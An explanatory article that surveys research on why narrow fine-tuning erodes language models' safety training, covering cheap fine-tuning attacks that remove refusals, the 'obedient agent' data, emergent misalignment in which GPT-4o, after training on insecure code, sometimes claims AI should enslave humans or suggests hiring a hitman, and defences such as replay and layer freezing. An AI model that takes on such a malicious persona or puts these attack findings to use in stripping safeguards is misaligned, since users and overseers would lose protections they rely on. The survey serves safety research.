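# Why narrow fine-tuning weakens a language model's safety broadly: the competing explanations

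## What happens to a safety-trained model after narrow fine-tuning?

Fine-tuning means training a finished language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to make it better at one job, such as answering customers' questions or writing code. The starting model has normally already been trained to refuse harmful requests and to behave as its developer intends. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that fine-tuning can undo part of this safety training, even when the new data have nothing to do with safety.

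Often the model stops refusing harmful requests, such as a request for a phishing email. Training on some datasets about one narrow subject makes the model give malicious answers on many others, even when users ask for nothing harmful. Researchers first described this effect in 2025 and named it emergent misalignment. They have proposed several competing explanations, but have not settled whether lost refusals and emergent misalignment have the same cause.

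### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model is a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Given some text, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Pretraining runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights to make each actual next token more probable. The resulting model can continue a chemistry lecture or an extremist pamphlet, but it doesn't reliably help or refuse. Developers train it to do both afterwards. In instruction tuning, they train the model on requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they collect people's judgements of the model's answers and train it towards the kind people preferred. Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests, with refusal as the desired answer.

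Fine-tuning usually works like instruction tuning. Each example has a system prompt $s$ (standing instructions from whoever runs the model), a user's message $u$ and a target answer $a$. Starting from the safety-trained weights $\theta$, the procedure looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ that makes

$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

as small as possible, which amounts to making the target answers as probable as possible. The sum runs over the new examples and nothing else. If the dataset holds only arithmetic, no term in it rewards the model for turning a burglar away, and no term rewards it for helping him. What becomes of the refusals depends on how a change of weights that serves one purpose carries over to other inputs, and the competing explanations are accounts of that carry-over.

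Training every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory and computation, so many experiments use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small additions to them. For a layer with a 4,096 by 4,096 table of weights (about 16.8 million), LoRA at rank 16 trains two thin tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, and adds their product to the original table. The two thin tables hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original count. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) note in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* that training such a small share is typically enough for large gains on the new task. Such training can also weaken the model's refusals.

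Some of the explanations concern what happens inside the model. As it processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations. A list of 4,000 numbers can be treated as a point in a 4,000-dimensional space. A direction in that space is an arrow from one region to another, for example from the average point for harmless requests to the average point for harmful ones. Researchers test what a direction does by adding it to the activations (steering) or removing it (ablation) and seeing how the answers change. They can also find directions without first choosing two groups to compare, by using a sparse autoencoder. This tool, which OpenAI applied to GPT-4o, breaks activations down into many directions, often ones a person can name.

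### Lost refusals

Research on how fine-tuning makes models stop refusing harmful requests largely starts with Qi, Zeng and colleagues' *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They fine-tuned two chat models: Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, whose weights anyone could download, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which outsiders could fine-tune only by uploading data to the company. Both models are long out of date, but their experiments produced most of the results that later work has tried to explain.

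The usual measure in this field is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests that a model complies with. The term comes from security research, but people also use it when there is no attack. Studies differ in what they count as complying. In *Safety Offset Learning*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) count every response that contains no refusal phrase, and separately have a language model grade each response from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (explicit harmful assistance). Qi and colleagues used a stricter measure. They wrote 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 kinds of use that Meta's and OpenAI's policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade the responses from 1 to 5. Their "harmfulness rate" is the share of responses that got a 5. A partly helpful answer to a harmful request can therefore raise a phrase-matching ASR without raising the harmfulness rate.

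They tried three kinds of data. The first was a handful of harmful requests with harmful answers. The second was ten hand-written conversations in which the model calls itself "Absolutely Obedient Agent" and carries out harmless instructions. The third was ordinary instruction data, such as a well-meaning developer might use, from the public collections Alpaca and Dolly. The table gives the harmfulness rate before and after fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the dataset, and the starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt.

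| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca, 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly, 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

A small amount of fine-tuning can weaken safety broadly. Llama-2 was trained on ten harmful examples for five epochs, which meant only five updates to its weights. The same attack on GPT-3.5 cost less than 20 US cents. After training on just those ten examples, the model complied with requests of every prohibited kind. The "obedient agent" conversations contained nothing toxic, and neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them.

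The Alpaca and Dolly rows are harder to explain, because nothing in such data obviously teaches a model to comply with harmful requests. In both models, the rise after Alpaca was about three tenths of the rise after ten harmful examples. Safety declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories, in both models and with every benign dataset. Larger learning rates (the size of each weight update) and smaller batches generally made the decline worse. Mixing 500 examples of refusals into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 19.7%, and 1,000 did no better, at 22.1%. Both figures are well above the model's 5.5% rate before fine-tuning.

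Qi and colleagues guessed at the cause but did not test their guesses. The model might have forgotten its safety training, or the goal of being helpful might conflict with the goal of being harmless. They also inferred from the harmful-example results that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Two of the main later explanations developed from these remarks.

More recent models also lose safety after benign fine-tuning, but the size of the loss varies considerably. Wang and colleagues describe the loss as comparatively modest in Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with three to eight billion weights. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that using LoRA to fine-tune Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, made both models substantially less safe, though harmful data reduced safety more.

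### Emergent misalignment

A model that has lost its refusals still needs a harmful request to cause harm, but narrow fine-tuning can also produce a model that behaves harmfully without one. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues) describes this effect. It appeared in *Nature* in January 2026, eleven months after the researchers first released the finding. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which a user asks for help with Python and the answer is code with a security hole. The answers contain no comments, warnings or explanations, and the researchers filtered the data to remove any mention of security.

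The model learned the task, producing insecure code on more than 80% of new coding requests. Its answers to requests unrelated to code also changed. It sometimes gave dangerous suggestions to users who said they were bored, and sometimes answered requests for philosophical thoughts by claiming that AI should enslave humans. It might advise a user fed up with their husband to hire a hitman. Unlike a model with broken refusals, the insecure-code model still refused most openly harmful requests.

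Much of the argument rests on two control experiments. In one, the researchers trained GPT-4o in much the same way, but on secure code. That model gave essentially no misaligned answers, so neither fine-tuning itself nor training on Python can be responsible. The other control, which they call educational, kept the insecure code but changed the user's message to request vulnerable code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. The broad misalignment did not appear here either. The target answers contain the same security holes in both insecure-code datasets, but the datasets differ in whether the user wanted them.

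Betley and colleagues concluded that the assistant's apparent intent during fine-tuning matters, not just the content of its messages. In the *Peer Review File*, one of *Nature*'s referees suggested that the educational prompts may instead be strong contextual cues that keep the new behaviour from spreading, without the model recognizing anyone's intent. The control is consistent with both explanations, but it rules out any account in which insecure code is enough by itself, regardless of context.

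Because the questions are harmless, counting refusals would measure nothing here. The researchers instead sampled free answers and had GPT-4o grade each one twice, from 0 to 100, for alignment with human values and for coherence. The score is an average over the numbers the judge might have given, weighted by their probabilities: if it puts 70% on 20 and 30% on 40, the answer scores 26. The supplement to *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* sets the cut-offs. Answers below 50 for coherence drop out, and of the rest, those below 30 for alignment count as misaligned. The misalignment rate is thus

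$$\frac{\text{answers with coherence of at least 50 and alignment below 30}}{\text{answers with coherence of at least 50}}.$$

An answer scoring 26 counts in full, and one scoring 31 not at all.

A model's measured misalignment rate depends on the questions it is asked. The best-known figure, about 20% for GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code and 0% before, comes from eight questions, including what the model would do as ruler of the world and whom it would invite to a dinner party. The researchers chose these questions partly because the answers were interesting. They also pre-registered 48 other questions to check that the effect did not depend on their choice of those eight. On the 48, the rate was 6%, as Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. The 6% figure is a better guide to how often such a model misbehaves across a range of topics, though neither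 set resembles a sample of what users ask. Answers to the same question also varied because the researchers sampled with some randomness, so the same model was sometimes malicious and sometimes decent.

The rate also varies with the model and the answer format. On the selected questions, it was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models. GPT-4o's rate rose when the researchers asked for answers as Python strings or in JSON, a data format used in programming, possibly because these formats resembled the training data. Researchers still dispute how general the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of twelve open models, while *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reported lower alignment after fine-tuning on insecure code in all four of the large models it tested.

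### When lost ability looks like lost safety

Fine-tuning changes both what a model can do and what it is willing to do, and in a safety test one change can be mistaken for the other. Vishnubhotla and colleagues encountered this problem when they fine-tuned small Llama and Qwen models on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions with single-letter answers. They then gave the models 1,840 harmful requests and used Llama Guard, a model Meta trained to detect unsafe content, to classify the responses. For Qwen3-4B, the share classified as harmful rose from 27% to 49%.

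Many of the outputs behind that apparent collapse of safety were single letters. The model had fitted its new format so closely that it answered a request for dangerous information with something like "C". Llama Guard often classified these replies as unsafe because they were unlike anything in its training. An ASR based on refusal phrases would also wrongly count them as successful attacks, since "C" contains no refusal.

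Fine-tuning can make a model look safe by damaging its ability to write usable instructions. Qi and colleagues found that training for more epochs on Alpaca did not necessarily raise the harmfulness rate further. They suspected that overfitting had made the model worse at answering all requests, including harmful ones.

Safety tests can disagree even when a model's answers are fluent. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the combination for which *RefusalGuard* reports a substantial loss of safety. In their most accurate version of the model, harmful responses rose only from 5.1% to 6.9%. The fine-tuned model was safer than the original on one of their four sets of requests and less safe on another. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, had already found that seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning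 set-up could change safety scores by a surprising amount. A difference of a few points between two studies is therefore poor evidence for any theory. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting perplexity, a measure of how improbable the outputs are according to another language model, so that readers can see whether the answers still made sense.

In evaluations of emergent misalignment, the coherence cut-off removes gibberish but lets fluent mistakes through to the alignment score, because the judge's instructions allow a completely incorrect answer to score 100 for coherence. A forum post, *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, describes a Qwen3-4B model, fine-tuned on customer-support conversations, that assured a user it was safe to push a metal rod into one hole of an electrical outlet. The judge counted this as misaligned, but the post attributes it to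 ignorance. Other answers counted against a model because they were written as database queries or drifted into fiction, patterns it had learned from the fine-tuning data. The misalignment rates fell when the judge was given a description of the training data and told to discount such cases.

This objection is weaker against the original experiment than against most others. If training on 6,000 pieces of code had caused misaligned answers by damaging GPT-4o's general ability, the model trained on secure code should have given them too, but its misalignment rate was practically zero. Betley and colleagues also report in the *Peer Review File* that the insecure-code models showed no noticeable loss of capability or knowledge. Recommending a hitman is also hard to explain as ignorance. The objection is more serious for small models and for misalignment rates of a few per cent, where a handful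 of confused answers can make up the whole result.

### Five explanations

In both effects the change reaches far beyond the training examples, and the training objective does not by itself explain why. Evans (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk by the researcher who supervised the insecure-code study, observed that a model could fit the data perfectly well by being malicious only when it writes code. But since every example shows bad behaviour, nothing in the data holds the old behaviour in place elsewhere. This accounts for why the change is free to spread. It leaves open why it does, and why secure code, which exerts no such hold either, did not have the same effect. The literature offers five main explanations:

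1. Fine-tuning overwrites the weights that supported refusal, so that the model loses its safety training as neural networks often lose an old skill while learning a new one (catastrophic forgetting).
2. Safety training adds only a small change on top of harmful abilities that it leaves intact, and a little further training is enough to expose them (the thin-wrapper view).
3. Fine-tuning shifts the model's activations, even on inputs unrelated to the new task, and so disturbs the internal geometry by which it tells harmful requests from harmless ones and refuses them (representational drift).
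4. The training answers are ones that a certain kind of character would give, and the model takes on that character, or persona, wherever it answers.
5. The model extends the patterns in its training examples to new inputs, as any learning system does, and how far the damage spreads depends on what the examples and the test questions have in common, with no change of character needed.

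## Does the model forget its safety training?

Catastrophic forgetting, which researchers have studied in neural networks since the 1980s, is the most obvious explanation for why a model stops refusing harmful requests after training on mathematics. Experiments partly support this explanation, but they also suggest that much of what the model seems to have forgotten is still stored in its weights.

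### How new training damages old behaviour

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new examples in small steps. Each step starts from the gradient of that loss, a list showing how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. The training procedure then moves every weight a little way in the opposite direction:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{new}}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Let $L_{\text{safe}}$ be the model's loss on its old safety examples. To a first approximation, one step changes it by

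$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{safe}}\cdot\nabla L_{\text{new}}.$$

If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the new task also strengthens refusals. If they point in opposing directions, it weakens them.

Fine-tuning can damage safety training because the same weights affect many behaviors. Suppose that raising one weight makes any answer more likely to open with "I can't". Every answer in a mathematics dataset opens with something else, so each training step lowers that weight a little. The dataset contains no refusals of harmful requests, which would raise it again.

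After thorough safety training, $L_{\text{safe}}$ should be near a minimum. Its gradient there is almost zero, and the formula above gives almost no change. What matters then is how sharply the loss curves upwards around the minimum. Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, use the approximation

$$\Delta L_{\text{safe}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\Delta\theta^{\top} H\,\Delta\theta \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\rho(H)\,\lVert\Delta\theta\rVert^2 .$$

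Here $\Delta\theta$ is the total change in the weights during fine-tuning, $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the old loss, and $\rho(H)$ is the curvature in the direction where that loss curves most sharply. The narrower the valley in the old loss, the smaller the change in weights that can make the model lose a skill. Direction also matters, because moving along the valley floor does no harm. But according to *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), updates that start at right angles to the safety-sensitive directions don't stay at right angles to them under gradient descent.

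### Remedies for forgetting

The standard remedies put back some of what the new loss leaves out. Replay mixes stored examples of the old task into the new data. Distillation trains the model to keep matching the outputs or activations of its earlier self. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) instead penalises changes to weights that seemed important for the old task, by minimising

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\left(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{safe}}\right)^2 .$$

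The Fisher information, $F_i$, estimates how sensitive the old loss is to changes in weight $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Doubling a weight's distance from its old value quadruples its penalty.

Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, applied these methods to refusals. They trained a LLaMA2-7B model with no prior safety training on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests that look harmful. They then used LoRA to fine-tune it on GSM8K mathematics problems, on classifying film reviews as positive or negative, or on Python code. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after fine-tuning, averaged over three sets of harmful requests, with Llama Guard judging the responses.

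| Method | What it preserves | Mathematics | Film reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Refresh Learning | stored refusals, replayed | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Dark Experience Replay (DER) | the old model's outputs on stored harmful requests | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| A-GEM | the loss on stored refusals | 0.9% | 1.6% | 0.4% |
| Learning without Forgetting (LwF) | the old model's activations on the new data | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
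| EWC | important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |

The two replay methods, Refresh Learning and DER, kept the attack success rate (ASR) below 1% on all three tasks, with only 250 stored examples for mathematics and film reviews and 500 for code. A-GEM also stores examples, but instead of training on them directly, it removes any part of an update that would raise the loss on them. EWC did far worse on mathematics. On code, it reduced the ASR to 8.7%, but the model solved only 8.5% of the programming problems, compared with 20.7% after plain fine-tuning.

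### Does a working remedy identify the cause?

Alssum and colleagues attribute the loss of safety to catastrophic forgetting, and the success of these methods fits that explanation. But replaying refusals should lower the ASR whatever raised it, because it trains the model to refuse. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) compares replaying refusals with matching the model's old outputs. Replaying refusals pushed the ASR well below the starting model's and made the model refuse many more harmless requests, while matching old outputs mostly preserved its behaviour.

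LwF is more informative, because it uses no safety data at all. The model sees only the mathematics problems, with an extra penalty if its last-layer activations on them move away from those of the safety-trained model:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{new data}}\,\lVert h_\theta(x)-h_{\text{safe}}(x)\rVert^2 .$$

This objective could not have taught the model to refuse, yet the ASR was 2.7%, compared with 66.0% after plain fine-tuning. Refusals must therefore have depended on something that plain fine-tuning changed but that the model could largely keep while learning mathematics. This result is consistent with forgetting, but it fits representational drift at least as well, since the penalty acts on activations. The LwF model may also have stayed safer partly because it learned less. It solved 20.4% of the test problems, compared with 24.8% for the plainly fine-tuned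 model.

The weak result for EWC on mathematics shows that this particular penalty protected refusal poorly, but it does not rule out forgetting. If training overwrites the weights that support refusal, protecting those weights should prevent the loss. However, EWC protects only the weights it estimates to be important, and it scores each weight separately, although a skill may depend on many weights changing together.

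### Erased or out of reach

A model can stop showing a skill because training has destroyed what supported it, or because the model no longer uses what it has stored. One way to tell these apart is to measure how much further training it takes to bring the skill back.

In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7b-Chat for ten epochs on the ten "obedient agent" conversations of Qi and colleagues. The share of harmful requests it refused fell from 100% to 0%. The researchers then collected ten harmful instructions, had the original model write refusals to them, and trained the damaged model on these for ten epochs. Its refusal rate rose to about 99%. The researchers found it implausible that ten examples could wipe out training on more than 100,000, and called such losses spurious forgetting.

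The quick return of refusals suggests that some safety training survived, but refusal is unusually easy to teach. The same short reply works for every harmful request, so a model might learn it from ten examples even if none of its safety training remained. Training a model that never had safety training on the same ten refusals would show how much the earlier training contributed.

Facts about individuals make a cleaner test, because nobody can infer one person's birthday from another's. Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a university, an employer and three other attributes. They trained a small model from scratch on statements about 100,000 of them and taught it to answer questions about the same people. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last training, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to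 around 10%.

To test how much of the old knowledge remained, the researchers took copies of the model from many points during the new training, retrained each for one epoch on half of the old questions, and tested it on the other half. The retraining didn't contain the tested answers, so the model could give them only if it still had them stored. The copy from after the first 150 steps recovered almost completely, and the copy from the end of the new training still reached 96%. The model had mostly lost the ability to answer that kind of question, and had lost very little of its knowledge.

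The first 150 steps changed the weights in nearly the same set of directions as the earlier question training had, apparently undoing it. Later steps used different directions, especially in the bottom layers, those nearest the input. Here too EWC hardly helped. At the setting that let the model learn the new people almost perfectly, accuracy on the old questions was 13%, compared with 11% without EWC. Zheng and colleagues found that EWC's importance scores did not single out the bottom layers, where they believed the forgetting began. Replaying a fifth of the old questions gave 77% accuracy, and freezing the bottom layers gave up to 44%.

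Freezing layers also helped preserve refusals. With the bottom six layers of Llama-2 frozen, the attack success rate after training on the "obedient agent" examples was 1.15% instead of 99.8%, though with only three frozen it was still about 80%. Freezing layers can make it harder for a model to learn the new behaviour, so this result is weaker evidence that the old behaviour had survived than the biography results are.

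### A shared shift that hides old facts

The biography experiment shows that stored facts can become inaccessible, but it does not show why. In *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a setting in which further training on new facts alone brings old ones back. They trained a model on facts about two sets of invented people, A and B, and drew the answers for each set from separate lists. For example, if the people in A came from one set of towns, those in B came from another. They then fine-tuned the model on new people whose answers all came from B's lists.

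Recall of B mostly held up, but recall of A collapsed before the model had learned the new facts, partly returned as the model learned them, and then slowly declined again. This training didn't include A's facts, so the model must have retained them through the collapse.

Palit and colleagues explain this with a small network that stores pairs of keys and values. A key stands for the question about a person, and a value for the answer. All keys have something in common, because the questions share their wording:

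$$k_i=\sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\;e_i .$$

The vector $\mu$ is the common part, $e_i$ is specific to fact $i$, and $\alpha$ (between 0 and 1) sets how much the keys share. The first layer turns each key into a hidden state $h_i=W_1k_i$, from which the network reads off the answer. For each new fact $b$, let $\delta_b$ be the gradient of its loss with respect to its hidden state. Training moves that hidden state against $\delta_b$ by changing $W_1$, and this also moves the hidden state of every old fact $a$, in proportion to how far the two keys overlap:

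$$\dot h_a=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_b\,(k_b\cdot k_a)\,\delta_b\;\approx\;-\alpha\,\bar\delta ,$$

where the dot marks the rate of change, $n$ is the number of new facts and $\bar\delta$ is the average of their gradients. The approximation holds because the specific parts of different keys are almost at right angles, so that each overlap is close to $\alpha$. Nothing on the right depends on $a$. Every old hidden state moves in the same direction at the same speed, and doubling $\alpha$ doubles the speed.

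This common shift is large only if the new facts push in the same direction, as they do here because all their answers come from B's lists. The shift raises the scores of those answers above the scores of A's answers, even though for most of A's facts the right answer still ranks first among A's own possible answers. When the new answers come from both A's and B's lists, their effects largely cancel and only gradual forgetting remains.

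The recovery comes from a normalisation layer, which rescales every hidden state to a fixed length. As the common part grows, the part specific to each fact has to shrink. This helps at first, while the specific parts still point to wrong answers for the new facts. Once the model has learned the new facts, the common part obscures the differences between them, so further training shrinks it and A's facts become readable again. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each old fact accumulate and cause the final decline. Without normalisation, the small network collapsed and never recovered.

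The mechanism held up in larger models. When Palit and colleagues subtracted the average change in the output scores of A's facts in the model trained on biographies, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. They then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. When the new facts were about invented people with random employers and cities, the model's recall of old facts collapsed and then recovered. It never recovered when the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, perhaps because the kind of product hints at the manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful. Even then, removing a single direction from the update to each table of weights restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction changed nothing.

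These experiments all concern facts rather than refusals, but benign fine-tuning does seem to meet the conditions for a common shift. Harmful and harmless requests reach a chat model in the same format, and the target answers in a mathematics dataset all comply, so training on them could push every response away from refusal at once. Recall of old facts also fell further at higher learning rates, much as Qi and colleagues found for safety. Removing the leading direction of each weight update from a model that had lost its refusals after training on mathematics data would test the idea directly.

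### Neurons shared by reasoning and safety

Forgetting requires some connection between the new task and the old behaviour. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Backfires*, looked for one between mathematics and refusal. They fine-tuned eight open models on mathematics problems and measured "misalignment", their term for the share of harmful requests that got a response scoring at least 3 out of 5 for harmfulness. This attack success rate (ASR) rose by about 5 percentage points on average after training on GSM8K and by about 1 point after training on two easier datasets. Training on the same GSM8K questions had no effect when the task was to copy out part of the text, so exposure to the wording of mathematics problems was not enough to raise the rate.

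The style of reasoning mattered more than the subject. The researchers rewrote the worked solutions to take shortcuts, such as accepting a first guess without checking it. The attack success rate (ASR) rose in all eight models after training on these solutions, but fell in five of the eight after training on solutions of similar length without the shortcuts.

To find neurons involved in refusal, Yan and colleagues reworded harmful requests so that models would reliably refuse them, then picked out the neurons that were more active on the reworded versions. Setting these neurons to zero raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 13 points on average and lowered mathematics accuracy by 18 points. Setting randomly chosen neurons to zero lowered the ASR by 2 points and mathematics accuracy by 7 points. Refusal and mathematics therefore seem to share some neurons, as the forgetting account requires.

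Whether mathematics training weakens refusal through those neurons is less clear. The researchers combined two measurements into one score, the reciprocal activation shift:

$$\mathrm{RAS}=\frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}\,\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}}{\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}+\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}} .$$

Here $\delta_{\text{safe}}^{-}$ measures how much activations shrink on safety prompts during fine-tuning, and $\delta_{\text{math}}^{+}$ how much they grow on mathematics. The score is high only if both are high. Its correlation with the change in ASR, measured at eight points during training, was 0.89 for Qwen3-4B but only 0.30 for Phi3.5-Mini, and averaged 0.65 over four models. Eight points from one training run are weak evidence, since any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. Random neurons provide a check on this, and their average correlation was only 0.06. For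 OLMo2-1B, however, it was 0.68, barely below the 0.71 for its safety neurons.

### Why refusals and not everything else?

Models that have lost their refusals usually remain fluent and capable. This is hard to explain if new training overwrites weights indiscriminately, because mathematics, coding and general knowledge depend on shared weights as much as refusal does, and should be damaged too. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on only 100 benign Alpaca examples raised the attack success rate against a safety-trained Llama 3 model from 0% to 85.7%. The same training did far less damage to two other skills that the researchers had taught their models.

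A comparison of this kind can mislead if the model learned one skill earlier than another or from more data. Ung and colleagues controlled for both. They trained a Llama-2 model on one safety task and then one capability task, with 2,261 examples of each, and repeated the training in the opposite order. In all nine pairings, training on the second task reduced performance on the first more when the first was the safety task. For example, a model trained to answer questions without social bias lost 43 points of accuracy on them after training on school science questions. In the reverse order, accuracy on the science questions fell by 1 point. The safety tasks were recognising toxic statements, avoiding bias and replying gracefully to criticism, so none of them measures refusal directly.

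But the asymmetry is smaller than it looks. In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on chemistry questions, tool use or American bar-exam questions, then tested a range of skills the model already had. At the highest learning rate, average scores fell by about 20 to 49 points on free-form tests and by only 3 to 8 on multiple-choice tests. The free-form tests covered refusal, mathematics, code and following instructions. The table shows scores before and after the bar-exam training, at the settings that best balanced learning and retention.

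| Skill | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 73.3 | 50.4 | −22.9 |
| Mathematics | 72.3 | 52.9 | −19.4 |
| Code | 60.1 | 45.4 | −14.7 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 77.2 | 65.2 | −12.0 |
| General knowledge (multiple choice) | 71.8 | 71.6 | −0.2 |

In this case fine-tuning harmed refusal less than mathematics. Studies that compare refusals with multiple-choice scores may therefore exaggerate how unusual the loss of refusals is. The pattern also looks like spurious forgetting, because a model that still picks the right option has kept the knowledge even if its written answers have got worse. But the difference in test format doesn't explain the results of Ung and colleagues, where the two safety tasks with the largest declines used a question-and-answer format, like the capability tasks, and the free-form safety task usually declined least.

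How much a model forgets depends heavily on the training settings. When Joshi and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on general-knowledge questions, one configuration lowered its performance on other skills by 33 points on average. Another, with a lower learning rate and smaller batches, taught the new task better without lowering its performance on other skills. In their experiments on Qwen, the distance the weights moved did not noticeably differ between runs with catastrophic forgetting and runs without it. The curvature bound implies that gentler training should limit the damage if it moves the weights less, but given the Qwen results, the direction of the move, or the curvature along it, must account for much of the difference.

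Curvature might also explain why safety is sometimes forgotten more than other skills. Ung and colleagues estimated curvature after training on each task and found markedly sharper minima for two of the three safety tasks. The third, replying gracefully to criticism, had a flatter minimum and was the least forgotten of the three overall. Across all six tasks, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting. The result is promising, but six tasks is a small sample, and it doesn't explain why safety training would end in a sharp minimum.

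Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, propose a more general reason: safety training uses very little data compared with pretraining. They model training as data compression and derive that, when further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to the size of that dataset:

$$|\mathcal D_i|\cdot\Delta D_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(P_\theta\,\Vert\,P_{\mathcal D_i}\right)\approx\text{constant}.$$

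The second factor is how much further the model's distribution of text moves from that of dataset $i$. If the pretraining text were 10,000 times the size of the safety data, the fit to the safety data would worsen 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining text. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one stretches further under the same pull. This would explain why general knowledge survives. It could also explain the experiment with equal datasets, since Llama-2's pretraining data probably contained far more school science than examples of how to avoid bias.

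The derivation assumes that the model trains on all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning comes last, without the earlier datasets. It also concerns how well the model fits text, which may not translate directly into refusals. *When Safety Routing Breaks* provides a rough check by comparing two versions of Llama 3, Align-256 and Align-10k, apparently named after the number of safety examples each received. After fine-tuning on the 100 Alpaca examples, Align-256 had an ASR of 85.7% and Align-10k had one of 59.6%. More safety data helped, which is consistent with the spring analogy, but even with roughly forty times as much, the model still complied with most harmful requests.

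## Does safety training leave harmful abilities in place underneath?

Experiments on spurious forgetting suggest that fine-tuning often leaves what a model learned earlier stored but unused. Safety training is also fine-tuning, so it may do the same to harmful abilities learned in pretraining, as the thin-wrapper view holds. There is good evidence that these abilities survive, but it is less clear what small change safety training makes on top of them and where in the network that change breaks.

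### A wrapper around an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues introduced the term "wrapper" in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (2023). Nobody can list everything a chat model learned in pretraining, so they worked with small models whose abilities they had chosen. They pretrained one on strings of letters, with tasks such as counting how often a given letter occurs. In one version, 99.9% of the counting examples were about the letter a and 0.1% were about b. They then fine-tuned the model to count b, using strings built so that b always occurred one more time than a.

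The rigged strings allow a shortcut. Instead of learning to count b, the model can go on counting a and add one:

$$\text{answer}=g(f(x)),\qquad f(x)=\text{number of a's in } x,\qquad g(n)=n+1 .$$

Here $f$ is the old ability and $g$ is the wrapper. After this fine-tuning, the model did badly when asked to count a's, so it seemed to have lost the ability. But if it had learned the shortcut, it must still have been counting a's internally.

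Jain and colleagues checked this in several ways. They searched for the neurons whose removal most improved the model's counting of a's. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate, removing just 5 to 15 neurons restored the old ability and made the model correspondingly worse at the new task. They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts one quantity from a model's activations, and found that it could still recover the number of a's from the intermediate layers.

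The last check was to train the model to count the letter a again. This took about 3,000 steps, modestly fewer than the roughly 4,500 needed by a model that had learned only to count b in pretraining. That model also needed a higher learning rate. When pretraining had included plenty of examples of both letters, the old ability came back within 100 to 1,000 steps.

An experiment with children's stories is closer to safety training. The researchers pretrained small language models to write stories with requested features, such as a plot twist or a bad ending, then fine-tuned them in various ways to stop writing twists. Finally, they trained the models to write twists again, and gave the same training to a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining.

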